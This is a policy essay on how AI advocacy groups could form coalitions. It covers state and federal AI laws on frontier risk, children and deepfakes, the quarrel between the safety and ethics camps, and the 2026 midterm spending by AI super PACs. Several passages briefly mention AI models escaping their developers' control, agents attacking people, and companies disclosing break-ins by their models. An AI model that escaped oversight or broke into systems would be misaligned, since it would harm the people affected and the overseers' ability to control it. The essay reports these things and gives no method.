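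The text from the New York State Senate (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

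SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives victims of an incident a right to sue.

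Congress addressed deepfakes in the Take It Down Act, which the President signed on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Platforms must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began enforcing that duty in May 2026. The penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC also runs a website for victims' complaints about platforms.

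The NO FAKES Act covers more than intimate images. It would give everyone an intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness, so an actor or a teacher could demand removal of an unauthorised copy or license an authorised one. It would also ban products designed primarily to make unauthorised deepfakes. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June, while Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating to pair it with KOSA in a preemption package.

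### Which tools the groups could share

These groups' tools overlap more than their aims do. In the table below, "would help" means a tool seems useful for an issue but none of these laws and bills requires it for that purpose.

| Tool | Children | Catastrophic risk | Deepfakes | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Would help | SB 53 and RAISE, to the developer's own standard | Would help with image generators | All three |
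| Liability to victims | SB 243 | Would help | NO FAKES | All three |
| Incident reporting | SB 243, yearly figures only | SB 53 and RAISE | Little use beyond victims' complaints | Two |
| Independent audit | KOSA, as introduced | Would help | Little use | Two |
| Whistleblower protection | Would help | SB 53 | Little use | Two |
| Labelling | GUARD and SB 243 | No use | Would help against deception | Two |
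| Age checks | GUARD | No use | No use | One |
| Takedown duties | Only for images of children | No use | Take It Down and NO FAKES | One |

Most of these laws did not yet exist when Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner (2024) argued for building on such overlaps, in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*. They argued that the catastrophic-risk and present-harms camps, which they call "doomers" and "ethicists", had been attacking each other while industry lobbyists gained an advantage over both. They listed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons.

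Two of these policies would make government more capable by giving regulators skilled staff and money, and by improving how scientists measure what AI systems can do. Current tests are easy to manipulate and hard to repeat. Three others would make more information available through independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents and compulsory disclosure by developers. Arnold and Toner suggested that, at least for some uses, federal agencies buy only AI systems that an outside auditor has certified, and that a public board supervise the auditors, as one does in American accounting. The last policy would hold developers liable for unreasonably dangerous systems.

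The table supports much of this list. Public expertise is probably the easiest item to share, since nobody has to give up a rule. The FTC needs people who understand image generators, and New York's new office needs people who understand frontier models. But the list omits age checks and takedown duties, which the children's and deepfake campaigns have put into their bills. Arnold and Toner were writing about different camps and did not claim to offer a complete programme. A performers' union that joined a coalition on these terms would spend most of its effort on other people's priorities.

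Advocates for different causes can also support the same tool, such as incident reporting, but need it to cover different things. Suppose a 15-year-old dies after months of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Under the RAISE Act, the developer would probably have nothing to report. One death is far below the threshold of 50, nobody stole the model, and it is hard to call a chatbot out of control when it answers as its makers allowed. If the chatbot came from a small company running someone else's model, that company would not be a frontier developer. Parents would benefit from incident reporting only if lawmakers widened both the definition of an incident and the list of companies that must report.

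The reports are also mostly secret. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and California gives them 15 days, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Both states shorten this to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. Both also exempt the reports from public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Arnold and Toner had in mind a system closer to the one in aviation, where investigators publish their findings and other companies learn from them.

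A shared duty to test can also hide a disagreement about what to test for. Experts check whether a model could help build a biological weapon by asking it technical questions and judging the answers. Checking whether it is safe for a lonely child would require long simulated conversations, because the harm may appear only after weeks of flattery. The two tests could share laboratories and rules on access to models, but a developer that ran only the weapons test could truthfully say it had tested its model before release.

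Lawmakers have been quick to drop the oversight measures that reach furthest inside companies. A draft of California's SB 53 required yearly independent audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an Assembly committee analysis. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped audits, along with whistleblower protection. New York's legislature copied several of California's legislative findings almost word for word but left out the one that praises whistleblower protections.

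Whistleblower protection deserves more attention from children's groups than it gets. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that California's general law protects only employees who report a breach of the law, that AI companies often use contractors to test their models, and that new dangers often break no law. SB 53 adds protection for certain staff who report a serious danger of catastrophe, but not for an engineer who reports that a companion app is making teenagers ill. Much of the argument in the current lawsuits over children and social media concerns what internal documents show the companies knew, so parents have as much reason as anyone to want insiders to speak.

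Liability has the widest appeal of any tool, but it works unevenly. An injured child or an actor whose voice was cloned could plausibly sue. After a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less than it should. Cases in between are now drawing interest in Congress. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Hawley wants technology companies to be liable when their AI agents attack someone, a position at odds with much of the Republican party. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

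### Age checks against privacy

To keep children out, a company has to check everyone's age. Under the GUARD Act, every adult who wants an AI companion would have to prove their age with an identity document, a bank account or something similar, and do so again periodically. People talk to these chatbots about illness, sex and violent partners, and a leak that linked such conversations to names could do great damage. To limit this risk, the bill would require companies to collect only the data they need, encrypt it in transit and not sell it. It would also let companies rely on an age check that an app store or phone maker has already carried out, so users would not have to show a passport to every chatbot company.

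A bill can also lead to age checks without requiring them. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation noted in Techdirt in June that KOSA's section of the KIDS Act disclaims any such requirement. But platforms would owe duties to users they "know" are minors, and Mullin expects cautious companies to check everybody so that they can show what they knew. His prediction is plausible because a company could face a lawsuit if it guesses wrong but would only annoy its users if it checks too much.

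*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for a technology policy think tank, recommends replacing age verification and bans with parental controls, transparency and narrower safeguards. Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy group, disagrees, and its chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, calls age assurance "the linchpin" of most rules for children.

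Part of this conflict disappears if a rule protects adults too. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, says that adults are just as vulnerable as children to manipulation by chatbots. A ban on designs that manipulate users would need no age check, because it would apply to everyone. The conflict remains where something is legal for adults but not for children, such as erotic chat. Privacy groups and parents' groups could therefore campaign together for safer design while taking separate positions on the GUARD Act. Some free speech advocates would still not join them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues that the government may punish people who misuse a means of communication but may not redesign it.

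### Takedown duties against free speech

Under the Take It Down Act, a platform could owe $5.3 million for leaving up 100 intimate images after valid requests, but it owes nothing for removing 100 lawful pictures by mistake, since the Act protects removals made in good faith. The Act also gives the person who posted a picture no formal way to contest its removal. A sensible company will therefore remove pictures before checking whether the requests are valid.

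For intimate images, many people would accept some wrongful removals, because an image that stays online for a week can ruin a schoolgirl's year, while a wrongly removed one can usually go back up. The NO FAKES Act requires harder judgments because it covers any realistic replica of a voice or face, including a mock speech by a politician. It exempts parody, news and documentaries, and it lets people object when a platform removes their work. But the platform has to recognise the parody, and it faces penalties of up to $750,000 per work if it has not made a good-faith effort to remove fakes. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, predicts that platforms will remove lawful material aggressively. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but four senators from both parties also raised concerns, mostly about speech. The industry is divided, since YouTube and TikTok support the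 bill.

The broader a takedown duty is, the more allies it loses. A coalition that wanted to include both the actors' union and civil liberties groups might agree on a duty that covers intimate images and fraud, and leave satire and commercial likeness to the union's own campaign.

### Limits on open models against access and competition

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter a copy. Small companies, universities and hobbyists value such models because they do not have to rent access from a large developer. The same freedom makes most of the tools in the table ineffective. A teenager can run an open model at home without an account or an age check, and a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

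Advocates focused on catastrophic risk therefore have the strongest reason to restrict open release, while restrictions are most likely to be opposed by groups that worry about concentrated corporate power. One of the main complaints from opponents of SB 1047 was its effect on open models. The RAISE Act mostly avoids this conflict. It counts publishing a model for others to copy or modify as deployment, so the developer must file the usual report first, and its security provisions apply only to unreleased weights. Someone who later removes the safeguards from a copy would probably fall outside the law, because it covers people who have used the required computing power themselves.

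Children's and deepfake groups can largely stay out of the dispute over open models. The GUARD Act regulates whoever offers a chatbot to consumers, and the Take It Down Act regulates whoever hosts the image, so both work the same way whether the underlying model is open or closed. These rules don't reach a person who makes a fake at home and sends it privately to a classmate, though criminal law may. Acting at the app or platform would usually be too late to prevent a catastrophe. A partner who wants limits on open models will therefore have to justify them by catastrophic risk alone, and should not expect parents to lose allies over them.

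### Rules for products against rules for general-purpose models

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects that most of these campaigns treat AI as a product. Regulators assess a car seat or a toaster by asking whether its dangers are acceptable. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the knowledge that makes it a good tutor also makes it useful to a criminal. Leicht argues that product rules leave no room to weigh these benefits against the harms, because a company cannot defend itself against one victim's lawsuit by citing all the people its system has helped. In Leicht's view, each interest group asks for a restriction on the harm nearest to it, and the restrictions accumulate until they stifle the technology or provoke a backlash that removes them all.

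Leicht also thinks product rules miss important harms. An AI agent that acts on vague instructions, or for many users at once, is hard to treat as one person's tool, so it is unclear who is responsible for what it does. Some damage comes from many products together. If smartphones and social media made teenagers unhappy, no regulator could have prevented it by judging the first iPhone. Product rules also do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Leicht would instead regulate inputs, meaning the companies that build AI and the computing power, data and models they control. Leicht openly accepts that this would allow "some preventable near-future harms".

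The point about internal use is hard to answer. The GUARD Act covers only chatbots open to the public, but the RAISE Act requires large developers to send officials a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The point about trade-offs is weaker. It holds for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. But a duty of care requires only reasonable steps, and a court can consider both the expense of a precaution and the benefits users would lose.

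Leicht's worry is justified in the case of the GUARD Act's definition of a companion. A teenager may use the same assistant for help with algebra and with heartbreak. If the conversations about heartbreak make the assistant a companion, the company must block the teenager from using it at all, even for algebra. If lawmakers narrow the definition to apps that sell romance, they exempt the general assistants that many teenagers use. McQue reports that technology companies are already lobbying for state chatbot laws that exempt some key products.

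Some coalition members can take Leicht's advice more easily than others. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already regulate by inputs, since computing power and revenue determine who must comply. But a children's charity can hardly tell parents to accept some preventable harm for the sake of progress, and a rule about computing power won't get a fake nude off a website. A workable division would make developers responsible for what only they can control, such as testing and security, and make app makers and platforms responsible for what happens between a product and its user. This would only partly answer Leicht's complaint about overlapping rules, because large companies would be subject to both sets.

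### Can pressure over children also reduce frontier risks?

Transformer's article argues that the child-safety campaign could help people worried about far larger dangers. The campaign is popular, whereas existential risk has been hard to sell to the public. The article cites polling in which 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector. Some of what children's groups want would also apply more widely. Common Sense Media backed an early version of California's AB 1064 that would have required developers to have their models audited for safety, which Weiss compared to crash-testing a child's car seat. A company with staff and procedures for finding harms before release could also use them to check whether a model helps people make weapons or shows signs of escaping control.

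Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is more cautious in the same article. He fears a patchwork of laws that place conflicting demands on companies, and would prefer one federal requirement for transparency and audits that includes risks to children. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose.

The table gives little support to the argument as it applies to existing law. The GUARD Act's main measures, age checks and chatbot disclosures, do nothing about catastrophic risk. The audit that would have helped both causes was removed from AB 1064 before the bill reached the governor, who vetoed even the weaker version because it might have amounted to a ban on minors using chatbots. KOSA included an audit when its sponsors introduced it, but an audit of social media feeds doesn't test whether a model can help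 make a pathogen.

There is better evidence that the campaign has changed who takes part in the debate. Hawley and Blumenthal, two of the Senate's most active members on child safety, now want federal testing of advanced systems. Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposed the House's child-safety bill as too weak, published a framework on catastrophic risks in October. The senators may also have brought a legal idea with them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the government block unsafe models and put AI companies under a duty of care, the standard that KOSA's supporters had spent years defending. Weiss believes that concern for children brought safety into a debate that had been about beating China. That may be so, but the AI companies' September disclosures about break-ins by their models could explain the senators'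 interest just as well.

Advocates also cannot assume that a child-safety law will become broader after it passes. The GUARD Act lets the Attorney General write regulations to carry it out, but forbids any regulation of the development, deployment or general operation of AI systems beyond what the Act itself covers. Advocates who hope to use the Act against frontier risks would first have to persuade its sponsors to remove that restriction.

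## One broad coalition or several narrow ones

The GUARD Act's sponsors will be more willing to listen to an advocate who wants to change the bill if that advocate has campaigned beside them, but the advocate may then have to defend age checks to friends in privacy groups. Every choice of partners involves a similar tradeoff. A broad coalition can reach more legislators but needs a message that all its members are willing to repeat, while a narrow one can ask for exactly what it wants but has fewer people to make the case. People who fear an AI catastrophe have argued about this choice more than anyone, because the public ranks their worry last and because they fell out early with some of their most likely allies.

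### The quarrel over the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to limit AI's harms. They objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected the damage AI companies were already doing. In a June editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* sided with the critics and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

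*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the complaints the two camps made about each other, while warning that the usual picture of the camps is a caricature. The ethics camp thought the safety camp believed the industry's hype, put numbers on disasters without evidence, and came from too narrow a part of society to notice harms to minorities. It also resented the safety camp's money and access to officials. Some of its members had suffered professionally for raising the harms of AI, often at the hands of companies that now invested in the safety camp's concerns or at least claimed to share them. The safety camp replied that its critics dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, often with insults such as "religion" and "fearmongering". It added that if the danger was real, working only on biased software would do nothing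 to prevent it.

Bristow and colleagues find that one factual disagreement between the safety and ethics camps causes most of their others. The safety camp expects that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while the ethics camp thinks the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it near zero will disagree about how urgent the problem is and how much money it deserves, and each may come to doubt the other's good faith. The camps also differ in their values. The safety camp tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to people who are already the most burdened.

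The two camps can support the same bill despite these differences, and Bristow and colleagues found that they often do. Both distrust the companies, blame competitive pressure, and want binding rules. Some in the ethics camp want the safety camp to admit first that talk of extinction can help AI companies, whether or not the danger is real, by making their products look powerful and drawing regulators' attention away from systems already on sale. A safety group could admit this without giving up any of its demands.

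### Does talk of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Bristow and colleagues advise the camps to test their contested claims where they can. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one such claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were assigned to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

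Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and in the first study they slightly increased it. The only result that supported the critics came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read.

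So a children's charity has little reason to fear that a partner's warnings about extinction will make parents care less about chatbots. But the experiments tested only members of a paid online panel, balanced for ideology and gender, who saw a handful of headlines once and answered in the same survey. On the main measures, participants also rated each danger separately, so they could become more worried about one without becoming less worried about another.

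A Senate committee can't do that with its calendar. Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, whereas the critics had complained chiefly about regulators, academics and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction, saying that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and official attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes another version of the charge, that talk of extinction creates hype which draws attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. It acknowledges, though, that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

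### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht, the critic of product rules, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that trying to build a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good, even by its organisers' own standards. Technical arguments about loss of control have never drawn large crowds to protests, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general. Leicht expects these causes, which are easier to explain and campaign on, to take over until the movement's leaders are asking for things that do little to prevent catastrophe.

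Leicht also thinks a movement would get stuck on demands that no longer work. Experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help because the way companies build AI keeps changing. A movement formed a few years ago might have demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Leicht considers both unworkable now. A small group of specialists can drop such a demand quickly, but supporters who have marched for it will feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. A movement against extinction risk has no such visible measure of progress, so its supporters have no accepted way to judge whether a change in demands is sensible or amounts to giving up.

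The remaining objections concern reputation. Leicht thinks the moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine. They might have ignored the angry phone calls if they had traced them to a campaign paid for by AI safety donors. Protesters can also embarrass experts who share their cause. Research on other movements suggests that a "radical flank", the most confrontational part of a movement, can help moderates if the public sees the two as separate. Leicht doubts the public would do so here, since the protesters and the policy institutes often have the same funders.

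An attack in April 2026 gave this worry some support. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, but was still named in the coverage. Transformer draws the opposite lesson, that frightened people are more dangerous when they have no organisation to join, and one crime isn't enough evidence to decide between the two views.

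### Coalitions on single issues

Leicht instead favours separate organisations that each speak credibly for one constituency on one subject, such as unions on work, artists on copyright, and young people on sexual images of children. The model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by supporting legislation on such images. A group like this is hard to take over because its members joined for one purpose. If it makes a mistake, the damage is mostly limited to that group. Leicht expects these groups to give the policy experts political cover from one fight to the next.

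This would suit parents and performers well, since they already have organisations and their bills are well advanced. It would work less well for people who fear a catastrophe, because an engineered pandemic could harm anyone, and no union or parents' association represents everyone. Child-safety groups also put their political strength into child-safety bills, which so far do almost nothing about frontier models. If AI-safety donors fund a youth group because it does not look like an AI-safety group, a reporter who finds the payments will have the story about fake grassroots that Leicht wants to avoid.

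Single-issue campaigns also tend to produce the pile of separate restrictions that Leicht deplores in *AI Is Not A Product*, which nobody has weighed against one another. A union that campaigns only on layoffs has no reason to ask how its bill fits with the actors' bill, though somebody has to. Partners in a broad coalition would at least argue about this among themselves before they reached Congress.

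In another essay, *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht proposes that safety advocates ally with people who favour rapid development, a partner most of these groups would never consider. Leicht argues that both sides take the technology seriously and stand to lose if populists set the terms. The safety side would get federal rules for frontier models, and the other side would get preemption of state laws. The alliance would span a wide range of ideologies but make few demands. It would leave out parents and unions, who would lose their state laws.

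### The case for a broad base

The Transformer article responds to Leicht largely by describing the turnout at a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. Most were men and nearly all were white, although surveys by the Seismic Foundation found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Alex McCoy, who runs outreach to the left for Humans First, argues in the article that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. On this view, the law will leave out the concerns of safety advocates who stay out of ordinary politics.

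John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on extinction risk, wants advocates to "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines recruiting an Ohio family. The father worries about his office job and the data centre being built behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older child wants to leave college for construction work. None of them is thinking about superintelligence. McCoy believes that a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power are the cause of both the family's complaints and the larger danger, so a campaign against that power would address both.

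Sherman's own career shows the risk in this. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired him to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips circulated of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. Plain speakers can help an organisation reach the public, but they will sometimes say things it cannot defend.

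Transformer answers the fear that a broad coalition would crowd out catastrophic risk by arguing that the issue is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so it has little prominence to lose. That argument was good in the spring but is weaker now, because by autumn senators from both parties were drafting bills to test or block dangerous models, even though no mass movement had asked for them. Safety advocates could now lose those provisions if their coalition partners traded them away.

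Supporters of a broad base often point to the climate movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest. She thinks very different groups could work together on climate because they agreed on the overall goal of slowing and reversing global heating. Rogers wonders whether the parts of the AI field could ever agree on a goal, and suggests that they meet regularly to look for one. Her view gives some direct support to the idea that a shared goal holds a coalition together, though it is one researcher's reading of one movement.

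The climate movement is a mixed precedent because it grew in the United States, but the issue still divided the parties. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who began in environmental policy, says in the article that AI campaigners must avoid the same division "at all costs". His group admits anyone worried about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Members therefore don't need a common philosophy, but the condition excludes parents who want safer chatbots and have no opinion on a pause.

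Rogers also offers evidence against Leicht's view of radical flanks. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021, and most people disliked it for that. Social Change Lab still credits the protests with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Those moderates had nothing to do with the roadblocks, though, and Leicht says AI groups would find it hard to keep that separation.

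### Arguing for catastrophic risk openly and alone

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction would rather say so than approach the subject through jobs and electricity bills. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley, spent years treating mass persuasion as a distraction, but in 2025 they published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In February 2026 they met Senator Sanders, who announced his bill to ban superintelligence that September. The meeting may have influenced him, though he had plenty of other reasons to distrust AI companies.

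One advantage of this approach follows from Leicht's own reasoning. Legislators respond to a movement when they can see that a particular law would satisfy it. Almost any AI law, even a useless one, can satisfy a crowd that is angry about everything from copyright to water use, but it is hard to satisfy people who want to stop superintelligence with a labelling rule. Arguing openly also avoids a trust problem. Transformer cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, who observed that outsiders find it hard to judge the safety community's stated motives when its tactics resemble a quiet pursuit of power. Residents campaigning against a data centre might reasonably feel used if they discovered that the campaign was really about extinction.

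Hoes and Gilardi's results are modestly encouraging for this approach, since five headlines shifted opinion a little. Advocates who argue alone can probably raise concern about their issue, but the public starts out much more concerned about other issues, and the people they persuade may still vote on those.

### The 2026 midterms as a limited test

The November elections allow some comparison of these strategies, because groups that wanted AI rules spent heavily and in different ways. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By Gage's count, super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, uses a different tracker and reports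 $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats.

Public First, the safety camp's network, supported candidates from both parties. Its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly tried to defeat politicians. A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. In an October letter, progressive groups threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The industry's network, Leading the Future, was on the opposing side.

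The results that Gage lists, leaving out the industry network's safe seats, look like this:

| Group and strategy | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, supporting | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future, supporting | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposing | 1 lost | 9 lost |

Public First's winning Democrats included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and its one successful Republican was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The populists' record is usually given as eleven wins out of eleven. That counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so together they defeated ten people.

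Party explains nearly all of this. Of the candidates the two networks supported in these races, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI debate backed them. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the industry, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

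A perfect record is also less impressive when a group picks its own targets. If nine in ten vulnerable Republicans were going to lose anyway, a group that chose nine vulnerable Republicans at random and spent nothing would still have about a 39% chance of seeing all nine lose, and a better chance if it picked the weakest. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same illusion in the record of the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. Their main network claimed success in about 92% of its races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare the candidates these groups spent money on with others who had similar prospects.

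The advertisements make the effect even harder to interpret. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter's response to either message does not show what that voter thinks about AI.

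Primaries are a cleaner test because members of the same party compete and a national swing matters less. In March, several of the industry network's candidates won Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, while Public First had mixed results, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The largest contest came in June in New York's 12th district, where Public First spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated its target but got another supporter of regulation. Safety donors outspent the industry and still lost, perhaps partly because of where their money came from. Rogelberg (2026) reports that on election night Lasher addressed both sides as "the two big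 AI companies". Leicht had warned that politicians would come to see safety advocacy as the work of interested funders, and Lasher was treating it that way even though he supported regulation.

Analysts also disagree about how much AI influenced voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, take a middle view, that AI touched the subjects that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. This seems the most plausible reading, because a voter who resents a higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that data centres mattered without having compared the candidates'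 views on AI.

The data centre ballot measures are better evidence of cross-party strength, because a measure has no party label. The industry lost 40 of 41, across ten states. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) sees this as a victory for people united in opposition. But they only had to agree about data centres, not about chatbots, copyright or extinction, so the populist alliance's clearest success was also a success for single-issue campaigning. They were also voting to stop something, so they did not have to write a rule for anything they wanted to keep.

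### When each form suits

When choosing between one broad coalition and several narrow ones, advocates should probably first consider how many votes they need. A state bill needs a majority and a governor's signature, and in a state that one party governs, a few well-placed groups may be enough. In the new Senate, a bill that all 56 Democrats support still needs four Republicans to reach 60. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 members of the House, including eleven Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Irwin and colleagues also expect the pressure of governing to split the Democrats, and each Democratic vote lost would have to be replaced by a Republican one. Public First's Republicans mostly lost, but advocates still need Republican votes. A coalition of progressive groups could therefore set the Democrats' agenda and still fail to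 pass a law.

A broad coalition is easy to maintain when the partners want the same remedy, such as skilled staff for regulators or protection for whistleblowers, but hard when some partners object to a remedy that others want, as privacy groups do to age checks. Groups that disagree in this way do better to campaign together on what they share and separately on the rest, even if that leaves the joint campaign with the less exciting issues.

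Polarisation changes which partners are useful. Before an issue becomes partisan, a joint appearance by people who normally oppose each other shows legislators that it is safe to support. Bristow and colleagues call such people "surprising validators", and they become harder to find as opinion divides along party lines. AI could still become a partisan issue or avoid it. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, wants the party to win back the ground it lost on AI safety by 2028, which suggests that some Republicans see more advantage in competing for the issue than in opposing it. If the parties do divide, a single large coalition will soon look like part of one of them. Separate coalitions would then work better, with conservative family groups asking Republicans, and unions asking Democrats, to support the same provision.

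A federal law on frontier models needs votes from both parties, which favours a broad coalition, but most of its remedies matter to only the safety camp. That camp could offer to help partners with their own bills in exchange for support, or keep its demand short enough that a union or a church group could endorse it without adopting the rest of its programme.

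## How much the partners must agree on

Partners can agree on just a single vote or policy, or they can go on to agree on principles and, in theory, on a full account of what makes a life good. A union or a church group can endorse one short demand about frontier models without agreeing to much else, and for some campaigns that is enough. Deeper agreements take longer to reach, but they help with more of the questions that come up later.

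### From one vote to a full account of the good

Partners need to agree on very little to work together on a single vote. In the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, each group could call senators and give its own reasons, but agreeing on the vote did not help the groups decide afterwards what a federal law should contain.

Agreeing on a policy takes longer because the partners have to go through a text together. A children's charity and a catastrophic-risk group might both want to protect whistleblowers in AI companies. They would have to settle whether the law covers contractors, which dangers count, and whether an employee may go to the press or only to a regulator. They could then respond quickly to amendments, such as a senator's offer to pass the bill without covering contractors, because they would know what they were giving up. They would still have no joint position on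 other policies, such as age checks.

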